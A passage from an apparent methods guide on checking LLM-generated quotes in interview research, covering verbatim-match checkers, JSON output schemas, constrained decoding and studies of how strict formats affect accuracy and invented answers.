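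Ellipses can also cause problems in soak. According to *Quote Verification Algorithm*, the software finds the beginning and end of an elided quote separately and by default sets no limit on the distance between them, so the quote that splices two nurses' words together could pass. The documentation states that the method can't definitively distinguish paraphrases from hallucinations, and it presents the scores as an aid to human judgment.

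### What failed matches turn out to be

The number of unmatched quotes that are invented depends heavily on the model. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions from research articles and support each claim with an excerpt and its line numbers. The models produced about 12,650 excerpts, averaging 128 characters. Software looked for each excerpt first on the cited lines, and then anywhere in the cited article, allowing for ellipses. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and inventions.

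| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Match anywhere in the article, ellipses allowed | Formatting difference | Paraphrase | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 93.6% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
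| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 55.5% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

(The last three columns are differences between the cumulative rates that Kartáč and colleagues published. Together with the column before them, they add up to 100%.)

For five of the six models, fewer than 2% of excerpts were invented, although 7% to 29% failed the exact test. Counting every failure as an invention would overstate DeepSeek's invention rate by a factor of 15. The sixth model, Mistral Small 4, invented about one excerpt in seven. GPT-5.4's low exact score is mostly due to ellipses, so banning them would have ruled out about one in eight of its excerpts unless the prompt also made it use fewer.

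Gemini assigned these categories, including those for its own failures. It agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample of 100, but recognised only 84% of the inventions in that sample, so the true invention rates may be slightly higher. The paraphrase column is a bigger issue for interview research, where even a faithful paraphrase is a fabricated quote if it appears in quotation marks. The same paraphrase may be good enough for a vet who wants to know what an article found.

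### Five million quotes and a backslash

The checker can be wrong on a large scale. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used a language model to extract traits such as adult size and toxicity, each with a short quote, from Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. Wang later used a database to search the descriptions for all 5,427,588 stored quotes and found 90.12% of them.

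That result is odd. Before storing any entries, the pipeline had rejected 1,025,226 of 10.8 million candidates because their quotes were not exact substrings of the source. If that filter worked as Wang describes, every stored quote should have passed the second search too.

Wang gives two explanations. The first is that about 246,000 quotes came from a "quick card" of structured facts in another part of the record, and the second search covered only the prose. The worst affected trait was a species' status under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, for which the search found 20% of the quotes. Leaving that trait out raises the overall rate to 93.49%.

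The second explanation is a fault in how the search handled quotation marks. The database stored the descriptions in JSON, a text format for structured data in which a quotation mark inside a text needs a backslash before it. Had a nurse said that managers called the rota "flexible", the two strings would have looked like this:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Quote | `They called it "flexible"` |
| Stored source | `They called it \"flexible\"` |

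The quote is genuine, but the search fails at the first backslash. The backslashes come from escaping, and decoding the JSON before searching it removes them. Wang doesn't say how many quotes failed this way. Even if every quick-card quote had failed, about 290,000 failures would remain, so escaping must have been very common or something else also caused failures.

Both faults are easy to catch early. An analyst can copy a few dozen quotes from the source by hand, including some with quotation marks, accents and line breaks, and run them through the checker. Any failure points to a bug in the checker. A few deliberately altered quotes will show whether it is too lenient.

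### Short quotes, transcription errors and translation

A very short quote can match by accident. The word "no" occurs in almost any interview, and a plain search will also find it inside "nobody". Some systems therefore set a minimum length. *Do More Roles* requires at least two words and eight characters. Eve's *Quote Verification* (2026), the documentation for a legal assistant, says the software doesn't check quotes under 20 characters because such phrases often occur in several places.

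That limit would work poorly for interviews, where decisive answers are often short. The most important thing Nurse A says about leaving, "Not leaving, no", has 15 characters. Searching for whole words within the cited segment would be better, because there is much less text to match by accident. Minimum lengths also don't transfer between languages. Wang's quotes averaged 17 characters, which is enough for an informative phrase in Chinese.

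Transcription errors cause a different problem, because a verbatim check compares the quote with the transcript, not the recording. Suppose speech-to-text software had written "I was fired" where Nurse A said "I was tired". The check would pass a model that copied the mistake and fail one that corrected it from context, though the failure would at least prompt someone to check the recording. Wang's project has a similar limitation because another language model wrote the species descriptions, so even a perfect match can't show that a plant is safe for a cat.

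Analysts should also check quotes against the file the model read. Research teams often keep a raw transcript alongside a cleaned version without the "ums" and false starts, and a quote copied exactly from one may not match the other.

String matching can't check a quote if the model returns only a translation of it. An English translation of a Spanish answer shares hardly any strings with the original, and embeddings that work across languages are a risky substitute if they overlook negation, as many English ones do. A practical solution is for the model to return the original words and the translation separately, so that software can check the original and someone who knows both languages can check the translation. Wang's pipeline does the first part of this by keeping the quotes in Chinese, although the trait values they support are mostly English labels such as "full_sun".

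## Output schemas and constrained decoding

To run a verbatim check, software needs the quote, the segment to search and the speaker's name to compare. If a model writes its analysis as ordinary prose, a program has to extract these and will sometimes make mistakes. Analysts can avoid this by giving the model a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values an output may contain. The model then returns a list of records with the same fields, usually in JSON, and software can compare those fields with the transcript.

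### A schema for the nurses' transcript

Suppose the analyst at the hospital has three codes: "intention to leave", "fatigue" and "pay". This schema would do for the five segments:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "records": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "segment_id": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]},
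          "speaker": {"type": "string",
                      "enum": ["Interviewer", "Nurse A", "Nurse B"]},
          "quote": {"type": "string"},
          "code": {"type": "string",
                   "enum": ["intention to leave", "fatigue", "pay"]},
          "interpretation": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["segment_id", "speaker", "quote", "code", "interpretation"],
        "additionalProperties": false
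      }
    },
    "no_evidence_found": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string",
                "enum": ["intention to leave", "fatigue", "pay"]}
    }
  },
  "required": ["records", "no_evidence_found"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An `enum` is a closed list of permitted values. The `required` lists make every field compulsory, and `"additionalProperties": false` rules out extra ones. A good response would be:

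```json
{
  "records": [
    {"segment_id": 4, "speaker": "Nurse A", "quote": "Not leaving, no.",
     "code": "intention to leave",
     "interpretation": "Nurse A was not thinking of leaving."},
    {"segment_id": 4, "speaker": "Nurse A", "quote": "I was tired",
     "code": "fatigue", "interpretation": "Nurse A was tired."},
    {"segment_id": 5, "speaker": "Nurse B",
     "quote": "I did look at other jobs, once.",
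     "code": "intention to leave",
     "interpretation": "Nurse B once looked at other jobs."}
  ],
  "no_evidence_found": ["pay"]
}
```

Some fields exclude an error altogether. Others only expose it, so that software or a reader can catch it.

| Field | Errors it excludes | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| `segment_id` | Locations that don't exist, such as segment 9 | A quote attached to the wrong segment |
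| `speaker` | Invented participants | Words credited to the wrong person, and interviewer speech coded as data |
| `quote` | None | Fabricated and altered quotes |
| `code` | Labels outside the codebook | Codes that don't fit their quotes |
| `interpretation` | None | Claims that go beyond the quote beside them |
| `no_evidence_found` | Labels outside the codebook | Codes that the model skipped |

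The speaker field helps catch misreadings, because software can look up the speaker from the segment ID and compare it with the speaker the model returned. If the model returns segment 5 with "Nurse A", it has probably misread who was talking, and its interpretation may rest on the same mistake. The analyst could also delete 1 and 3 from the list of IDs so that the model can't cite the interviewer's turns. The model could still copy "Did you think of leaving?" and attach it to segment 4, but the quote would then fail the verbatim check against that segment.

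The last field gives the model a way to report that it found no evidence for a code. Every code should appear either in the records or in `no_evidence_found`, and software can flag any code that appears in both or in neither. Software can also count the different speakers behind each code, which helps with claims about "most nurses". In this example, however, it would count two nurses under "intention to leave", even though one of them denied that she intended to leave. Anyone who plans to count speakers should add a field that records whether each passage is evidence for or against the code.

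Long transcripts can exceed the providers' limits on schemas. OpenAI allows 1,000 enum values per schema, according to its developer guide, *Structured outputs*. A codebook of 40 codes, listed twice as above, and three speakers would leave room for 917 segment IDs. If the IDs are consecutive numbers, the schema can set a minimum and a maximum instead of listing each one. OpenAI and Google support minimums and maximums but Anthropic doesn't, according to their guides, which are all titled *Structured outputs*.

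Anthropic also tells customers not to put protected health information in a schema, because it caches schemas for up to 24 hours without the protections it gives to prompts and responses. The speaker list for a study of patients should therefore contain labels such as "P01" instead of names.

### Field order

Models generate text from left to right, so the order of the fields determines what the model has already written when it reaches each one. The schema above follows the quote-first order, with the quote before the code and the interpretation. The list of codes without evidence comes last so that the model copies out any supporting passages before it lists the codes that have none.

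Listing the quote before the interpretation in the schema doesn't always make the model write the quote first. OpenAI states that its models follow the schema's order, but Anthropic's models write all the required fields before the optional ones. An analyst might well make the quote optional, because some claims have none, and the model would then write each required interpretation before its quote. Making every field required avoids this.

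Gemini used to be worse at keeping the schema's key order. Castillo tested 100 randomly generated schemas in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, and Gemini returned the keys in alphabetical order every time. In the nurses' schema, alphabetical order would put `no_evidence_found` before all the records, and the fields in each record would run code, interpretation, quote, segment ID, speaker. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced better adherence to the schema's order, but it still seems worth checking the order in one raw response before processing fifty interviews.

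Based on the controlled test of quoting order, a scrambled order may not make the labels worse, but it prevents anyone from checking each quote before the model interprets it.

### How constrained decoding works

A schema in a prompt is only an instruction, and the model can fail to follow it. Constrained decoding, which GopherCite used to keep its quotes verbatim, can enforce the schema instead. The procedure in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) is typical:

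1. **Compile.** Before generation starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output.
2. **Find the permitted tokens.** At each step, it works out which tokens could come next, given the rules and the output so far.
3. **Mask.** It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. **Renormalise and choose.** It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, picks a token, and returns to step 2.

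If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability of a permitted token is:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summing over every s in A

For all other tokens, p′(t) = 0.

Suppose the model has just written `"segment_id": ` and its probabilities for the next token are as follows (made-up numbers again, ignoring all other tokens):

| Next token | p | Permitted? | p′ |
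|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.24 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.12 | No | 0 |
| An opening quotation mark | 0.06 | No | 0 |
| null | 0.02 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.80, so the new probability of 4 is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. The quotation mark would have started a string, such as "turn 4", where the schema requires a number.

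Now suppose the model gives 6, a segment that doesn't exist, a probability of 0.90, with 0.06 for 4, 0.03 for 5 and 0.01 for 2. The permitted tokens add up to only 0.10, and dividing by that gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 again, so the output doesn't show that the model put most of its probability on 6. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written 6, which anyone could have seen was wrong, instead of a plausible wrong number. An enumerated list excludes invented locations but can replace them with real but wrong ones, so the software still has to look for the quote in the segment.

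Instead of a grammar, some engines use a finite-state automaton, a simpler device with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. OpenAI chose grammars because an automaton generally can't handle structures that nest inside themselves to any depth. The nurses' schema has a fixed depth, so either would work.

Neither does much inside the quote field. The schema only requires a string there, so almost every token is permitted until the closing quotation mark. "I was exhausted" is as valid a string as "I was tired". (GopherCite's constraint forced exact copying, but an ordinary schema has no such rule.)

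### Prompted JSON, JSON mode and enforced schemas

People use "structured output" loosely for three arrangements with different guarantees.

| Arrangement | What it enforces | What can still go wrong with the form |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | Nothing | Broken JSON, commentary around it, missing fields |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON | Missing, renamed or extra fields, and values outside the lists |
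| Schema-enforced decoding | Valid JSON that follows the schema | Refusals, cut-off responses, and faults in the engine |

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) relied on the prompt to get structured output, asking 13 models for lists of computer-science references in a strict JSON format with fields for author, title, venue, year and type. Of 22,800 interactions, 20,653 (90.58%) produced well-formed JSON. Claude Sonnet 4 produced it every time, while a small ByteDance model did so in less than half of its interactions. Because of malformed JSON and other extraction failures, the researchers lost about 12% of the references they had expected. In an interview study, a similar loss could remove whole transcripts from the analysis.

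Well-formed JSON did not mean that the references were genuine. Claude's formatting was perfect, but about 22% of its references were invalid. Grok 4 Fast produced well-formed JSON 99% of the time, but 80% of its references were invalid. The researchers asked for references in a given field, not passages from a supplied text, so these rates don't carry over to transcripts.

JSON mode would allow the response `{"summary": "The nurses are tired"}` even if the prompt had specified the nurses' schema. In this mode, a model may also generate whitespace until it reaches its token limit if the prompt doesn't include an instruction to produce JSON. OpenAI recommends schema enforcement wherever a model supports it.

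*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared three decoding methods on 100 instructions with matching schemas. A grammar for JSON in general did better than unconstrained decoding, and a grammar built from each schema did better than both. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on its own benchmark, and that adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

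### Compliance and coverage

OpenAI's 100% figure applies to schemas that its engine supports. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 real schemas and measured each engine's declared and empirical coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output followed the schema in their tests. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how reliably an engine follows the schemas it accepts.

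Here are their results for two groups of schemas from GitHub:

| Engine | 10–30 fields: accepted | 10–30 fields: output complied | 100–500 fields: accepted | 100–500 fields: output complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
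| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

The open engines and the prompt-only condition used a Llama model with only one billion parameters, and OpenAI used its own model, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. OpenAI rejected most of the schemas, but nearly all of those it accepted produced compliant output. Rejecting a schema is safer than enforcing it badly, because a rejection produces an error message and bad enforcement may not.

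These figures probably shouldn't alarm anyone planning an interview study. The nurses' schema has seven fields, and Geng and colleagues excluded GitHub schemas with fewer than ten fields from the experiments because they were too easy. The providers have also had almost two years to improve, and Google has since widened the range of schemas Gemini accepts.

More recent tests also show high but imperfect compliance. In *The Format Tax* (2026), grammar-constrained decoding raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2% across six open models and four formats, and from 65.0% to 96.2% for JSON alone. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), GPT-5.6's output complied with the schema 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a small model fine-tuned for the task and run without constraints. The same project corrected an earlier claim that Claude's service rejected 62% of schemas. In a run of 100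 calls, 45 had failed because of rate limits and only 10 because of the schema.

An engine can also enforce the wrong rules. Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if it allows output that the schema forbids, and over-constrained if it blocks output that the schema allows. In tests of 45 categories of schema features, they found at least one under-constrained case in 38 categories for XGrammar and in only one for Guidance, though XGrammar accepted more of the schemas. An audit in *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted complete JSON texts that broke the original rules. One schema explicitly required an object (JSON's structure in curly brackets), but XGrammar accepted the number 0.

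The audit deliberately searched for failures, so its results are weak evidence of how often they happen in practice. But it gives analysts a reason to run every response through an ordinary schema validator. Validators are free, and they check the finished text against the original schema, so they work even if the engine compiled the schema incorrectly.

### Valid form, not true content

If the engine accepts the schema and compiles it correctly, and the model finishes its response without refusing or reaching the token limit, the output is valid JSON with the required fields and a permitted value in every enumerated field. Even then, Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enumerated values, so a search for "intention to leave" should ignore case.

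Interviews about drug use or self-harm might trigger refusals. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning can also trigger them, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Software should set refused and truncated responses aside for another attempt. Otherwise, an interview that the model never analysed could be recorded as containing no evidence.

The schema guarantee does not cover whether the values are true. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answers with a verified one. GPT-5.4's output passed the schema check 99.3% of the time. But the highest share of values that any model got exactly right was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on speaker-labelled meeting transcripts.

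The last figure is relevant to interviews because meeting transcripts are the closest of these sources to them. The scoring is severe, so the figure is not an error rate in the usual sense. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American", and so do correct items in the wrong order. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Still, some of the errors were real. For example, a model wrote "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". A schema can't detect that error, since both values are strings.

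Enforcing a schema doesn't ensure that the values are correct. In *STAGE* (2026), constraining an untrained four-billion-parameter model with a grammar improved the structure of its output but not the values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores form and content separately for this reason. Google advises developers to check the values in their own software, because output can follow the schema and still be wrong. Whether the constraint itself makes the values worse is more disputed.

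### From theme to segment

The records connect codes to quotes and quotes to segments. To connect themes as well, the analyst can run a second step in which the model groups the codes, with a schema that lists only the codes that have at least one checked quote. The theme from the inductive analysis of the nurses' interview would then look like this:

| Theme | Code | Quote | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
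| Colleagues make up for poor management | unexplained changes | nobody told us why | 2 |
| Colleagues make up for poor management | support from colleagues | my team kept me going | 4 |

A sceptical reader can trace each row back to the transcript and may well decide that two remarks are weak support for such a theme. If the quote from segment 2 turns out to be wrong, software can also use the links to list every theme that depends on it.

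In *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis*, Gao, Prakash and colleagues (2025) built MindCoder, a tool that divides the analysis into a chain of prompts, from text to codes and from codes to themes, and passes structured output from each step to the next. It checks the codes and themes against the original data and shows the intermediate results to the analyst, who can revise them. The final codebook comes with the original data and a log of the analyst's actions.

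Twelve people used both MindCoder and the AI coding feature of Atlas.ti, an established program for qualitative analysis, and two outside experts assessed the results. The experts found MindCoder's results significantly more trustworthy. The people doing the analysis judged trustworthiness mostly by whether they could revise the output and trace it to the original text. People receiving the results cared more about explicit criteria such as credibility, transparency and verifiability. The study measured perceived trustworthiness but did not count false quotes or unsupported codes. The two tools also differ in many ways, so traceability may not be why the experts found MindCoder's results more trustworthy.

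*DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) presents a tool designed for Reddit posts. The tool drafts codes from part of the data, and the researcher corrects them in an editable codebook before the model codes the rest. Structured prompts set the output format at each phase. If the researcher later redefines a code, the software applies the change to the coded passages and the themes.

Eighteen qualitative researchers tried it and reported a lower workload. They often verified and reworked the model's suggestions, but spent more of their reflection on checking its output than on questioning their own assumptions. Novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much, even though they could inspect and edit it at every stage. Sharma and colleagues also report strong agreement between the model's suggestions and the researchers' final versions, but the researchers had started from those suggestions,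 so agreement would also be high if they had accepted them without much scrutiny.

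## How format constraints affect accuracy and invented answers

Some researchers argue that strict formats make models less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from maths and logic problems. For interview studies, the greater danger is probably a schema that requires the model to fill every field.

### The 2024 dispute

The argument began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), who gave five models the same questions with instructions to answer in prose, JSON, XML or YAML. Three tasks needed reasoning: school maths problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. Four were classification tasks, such as picking a patient's disease from a list of 49. These were their results on the maths problems, averaged over nine wordings of the prompt:

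| Model | Correct in prose | Correct in JSON | JSON that software couldn't parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 84.2% | Not reported |

Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the drops. This is clearly true of GPT-3.5, but broken JSON could account for nearly all of Claude's drop and most of Llama's.

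JSON mode reduced accuracy even more on the last-letter task, where GPT-3.5 fell from 56.7% to 1.8%. The model had put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. On classification, JSON mode was often at least as accurate as prose. For example, Gemini picked the right disease 84.9% of the time in JSON mode and 41.6% in prose.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by the developers of Outlines, an open constrained-decoding engine, Kurt objected to Tam and colleagues' prompts and marking. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama "You must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, the fields or any particular tool. For the marking, Tam and colleagues had used another language model to extract the answers from prose, and measured accuracy depends a lot on the extraction method. One set of recorded answers scored 35% with a strict search pattern,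 57% with the extracting model and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three: 78% against 77% on maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on swapped objects. The rerun is better evidence that the format did no harm than that it helped, because Kurt's company has an interest in the outcome and the four-point gain on last letters amounts to only six of 150 questions. Tam and colleagues also found only small differences when they tested OpenAI's enforced schemas on GPT-4o mini. Scores with the schemas were 3 points lower than with prose on maths, 1 point lower on swapped objects and 3 points higher on last letters.

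### No room to reason

One explanation for the drops in accuracy is that a strict format can leave the model no room to work out the answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation. If the format permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to decide in a single step.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a strict output format can limit which problems a model can solve. In a single step, a model with a fixed number of layers can compute no more than a certain class of shallow circuits can. Theorists widely believe that such circuits can't solve some problems, such as determining whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the output grammar lets the model write out its reasoning before the answer, this limit disappears in principle. The proof covers only grammars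 with a finite set of outputs, and it doesn't predict how much accuracy a real model will lose.

In an extreme case measured by Fan (2026) in *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it could reason freely, but 10% when it had to submit the answer through a function call, a structured message meant for other software. It generally left out the reasoning when it used the function call.

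### How masking distorts the distribution

The other explanation is that constrained decoding itself can force the model into unlikely output. The mask blocks a token only if no valid output could follow it. It doesn't account for how probable the valid continuations are, so the model can generate a token after which the only permitted ending has a low probability.

Suppose a schema has a field for each nurse's position on leaving, with the permitted values "considering it", "ruled out" and "no evidence". After reading Nurse A's "Not leaving, no", the model would usually write "no intention", which isn't on the list. Here are some made-up probabilities, treating each word as one token:

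| Whole answer | Model's own probability | After masking | Model's own probability, rescaled over permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intention | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| no evidence | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| ruled out | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| considering it | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The mask permits all the opening words, so it changes nothing at the first step, and the model starts with "no" 80% of the time. The model then gives "intention" a probability of 0.95 and "evidence" 0.05, but the mask blocks "intention". The output is therefore "no evidence" 80% of the time, even though the model assigned "ruled out" more than four times the probability of "no evidence".

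Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with Mixtral, an open model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral complied about 90% of the time. Compliance fell to 30% under a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Whenever the model started with 0, it had to finish with 00000. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the bias for a model that assigns equal probability to both digits at every step. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but masking disallowed digits produces it half the time.

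The remedy in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* is to weight each permitted token by its prospects:

new weight of t = p(t) × c(t)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and c(t) is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if left unconstrained after t. In the example, c is 0.05 for "no" and 1 for "ruled" and "considering". The weights are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.02, and rescaling them gives the last column of the table.

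Computing c exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, so Park and colleagues approximate it. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with c = 1 for every permitted token, which is ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers c along the sampled path according to how much probability the mask blocked there. With enough samples, the output converges on the right distribution. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took up to 20 times as long as plain masking. Their alternative trains a small model to estimate c in advance and takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking, but they tested it on logical formulas and database queries, not on JSON records.

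An easier option is to list the permitted values in the prompt and avoid labels that start the same way as an answer the model is likely to give but the format forbids. Renaming "no evidence" to "absent" would fix the problem in the example.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that seems to contradict this. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is permitted, masking can't make that answer less likely. The example is consistent with the proof, since "ruled out" has a probability of 0.18 with or without the mask. But "no intention" counts as wrong in the proof even without the mask, because it isn't a valid value, although a person would have accepted it. Masking replaces it with a valid value that has the wrong meaning.

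### Reasoning first, formatting later

The simplest fix is to put a free-text reasoning field before the answer, as Kurt's schema did with a 250-character limit. This isn't always enough, since the formats in *The Format Tax* also left room for reasoning before the answer and six open models still lost accuracy on most combinations of task and format. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it took off another 1.6. Correcting the distortion caused by the mask could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

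A more thorough fix is to have the model answer in prose first, with no mention of a format, and then convert the answer in a second call. In *The Format Tax*, this two-pass method significantly improved accuracy over the single-pass method in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. Fan found that reasoning before formatting recovered 80% of the accuracy Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o mini had lost.

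Two passes use roughly twice as many tokens as one. With interviews, the second pass also gives the model another chance to miscopy a quote, so the verbatim check has to run on the final records rather than the prose draft.

CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues built on their proof, works in one pass. The model is prompted to put formal expressions between the markers << and >>. The grammar constrains the output only between these markers, and the model writes freely everywhere else. It can switch between the two modes as often as it needs to.

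| Model and task | Free reasoning | Constrained decoding | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths with symbols | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths with symbols | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translating text into logic | 32% | 39% | 46% |

Across nine models on the maths task, CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points. On the logic task, even ordinary constrained decoding beat free reasoning, because a solver had to parse the output and only 57% of Llama's unconstrained translations were well formed. CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, so analysts can't use it with commercial services that don't provide them.

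### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The accuracy loss from format constraints has mostly disappeared in some newer commercial models, at least with simple schemas. In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored one to three points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format, and enforcing a JSON schema did not lower accuracy overall. Other formats were riskier. Enforcing an XML grammar lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points.

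In Fan's tests, Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% in JSON. However, the JSON prompt required the known values, the approach and a check of each step as well as reasoning and an answer, and many responses hit the token limit before they were finished. With a prose prompt that required the same details, Haiku scored 80.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy under the same JSON prompt. The stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

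Studies of open models disagree about the effect of enforcing a format. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that enforcement matched or beat merely requesting the format when the prompt was the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3 points, although requesting JSON had made little difference. A worse early figure for Qwen turned out to be an artefact of cutting off its reasoning, so the token limit is the first thing to check if accuracy drops sharply after a schema is added.

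Format constraints probably harm interview coding less than maths, since picking a code for a passage is closer to the classification tasks on which JSON often helped. *STAGE* tested extraction from text into JSON and found that adding a grammar to a model already trained for the task lowered the accuracy of the values by two points. A loss of that size would matter less than the disagreements between human coders. Still, with a small open model, it's worth comparing results on a few interviews coded with and without the format enforced.

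### When the schema demands an answer

These accuracy tests use questions that have answers. In an interview, some codes have no matching passage, like "pay" in the nurses' transcript.

The schema in the previous section allows any number of records for a code, including none. Suppose the analyst had instead required exactly one complete record per code, which is convenient for filling a spreadsheet. Even if the model strongly favours null (JSON's empty value) as the segment ID for "pay", the mask makes it pick a real segment. It could then produce this record:

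```json
{"code": "pay", "segment_id": 2, "speaker": "Nurse A",
 "quote": "It changed twice in March",
 "interpretation": "Nurse A's pay changed twice in March."}
```

The quote is verbatim and the segment and speaker are correct, so the record passes every check that software can easily make. But the claim is false, because "it" referred to the rota.

A better schema lets the model write this:

```json
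{"code": "pay", "evidence": null}
```

When evidence exists, `evidence` contains the segment ID, speaker, quote and interpretation. Making the whole group nullable is safer than making each field nullable separately, because separately nullable fields would allow an interpretation with no quote.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do when a form has fields for information the source doesn't contain. The main test used 40 social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so any description of the replies was invented. Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting and had them answer in three formats: prose, a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, and a schema that required an answer.

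| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with an empty option | Invented with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

Haiku invented no answers, but this is weak evidence that it avoids fabrication, because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials. Opus also refused in most of its trials.

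Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. The GPT-5.5 results are strong evidence for this, since the hallucination rate rose from almost zero to 100% when only the format changed. The evidence from most of the open models is weaker because they were already inventing reactions in prose. Letting those models leave a field empty helped little, and five open models invented answers in every trial under constrained decoding, even though the grammar let them write "insufficient evidence". An analyst using a small model therefore can't assume that a nullable field will stay empty when it should.

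Telling the model not to guess wasn't a reliable fix either. An instruction not to infer people's sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%, but with required fields it made no difference for four of six models. (There were only ten trials per model.)

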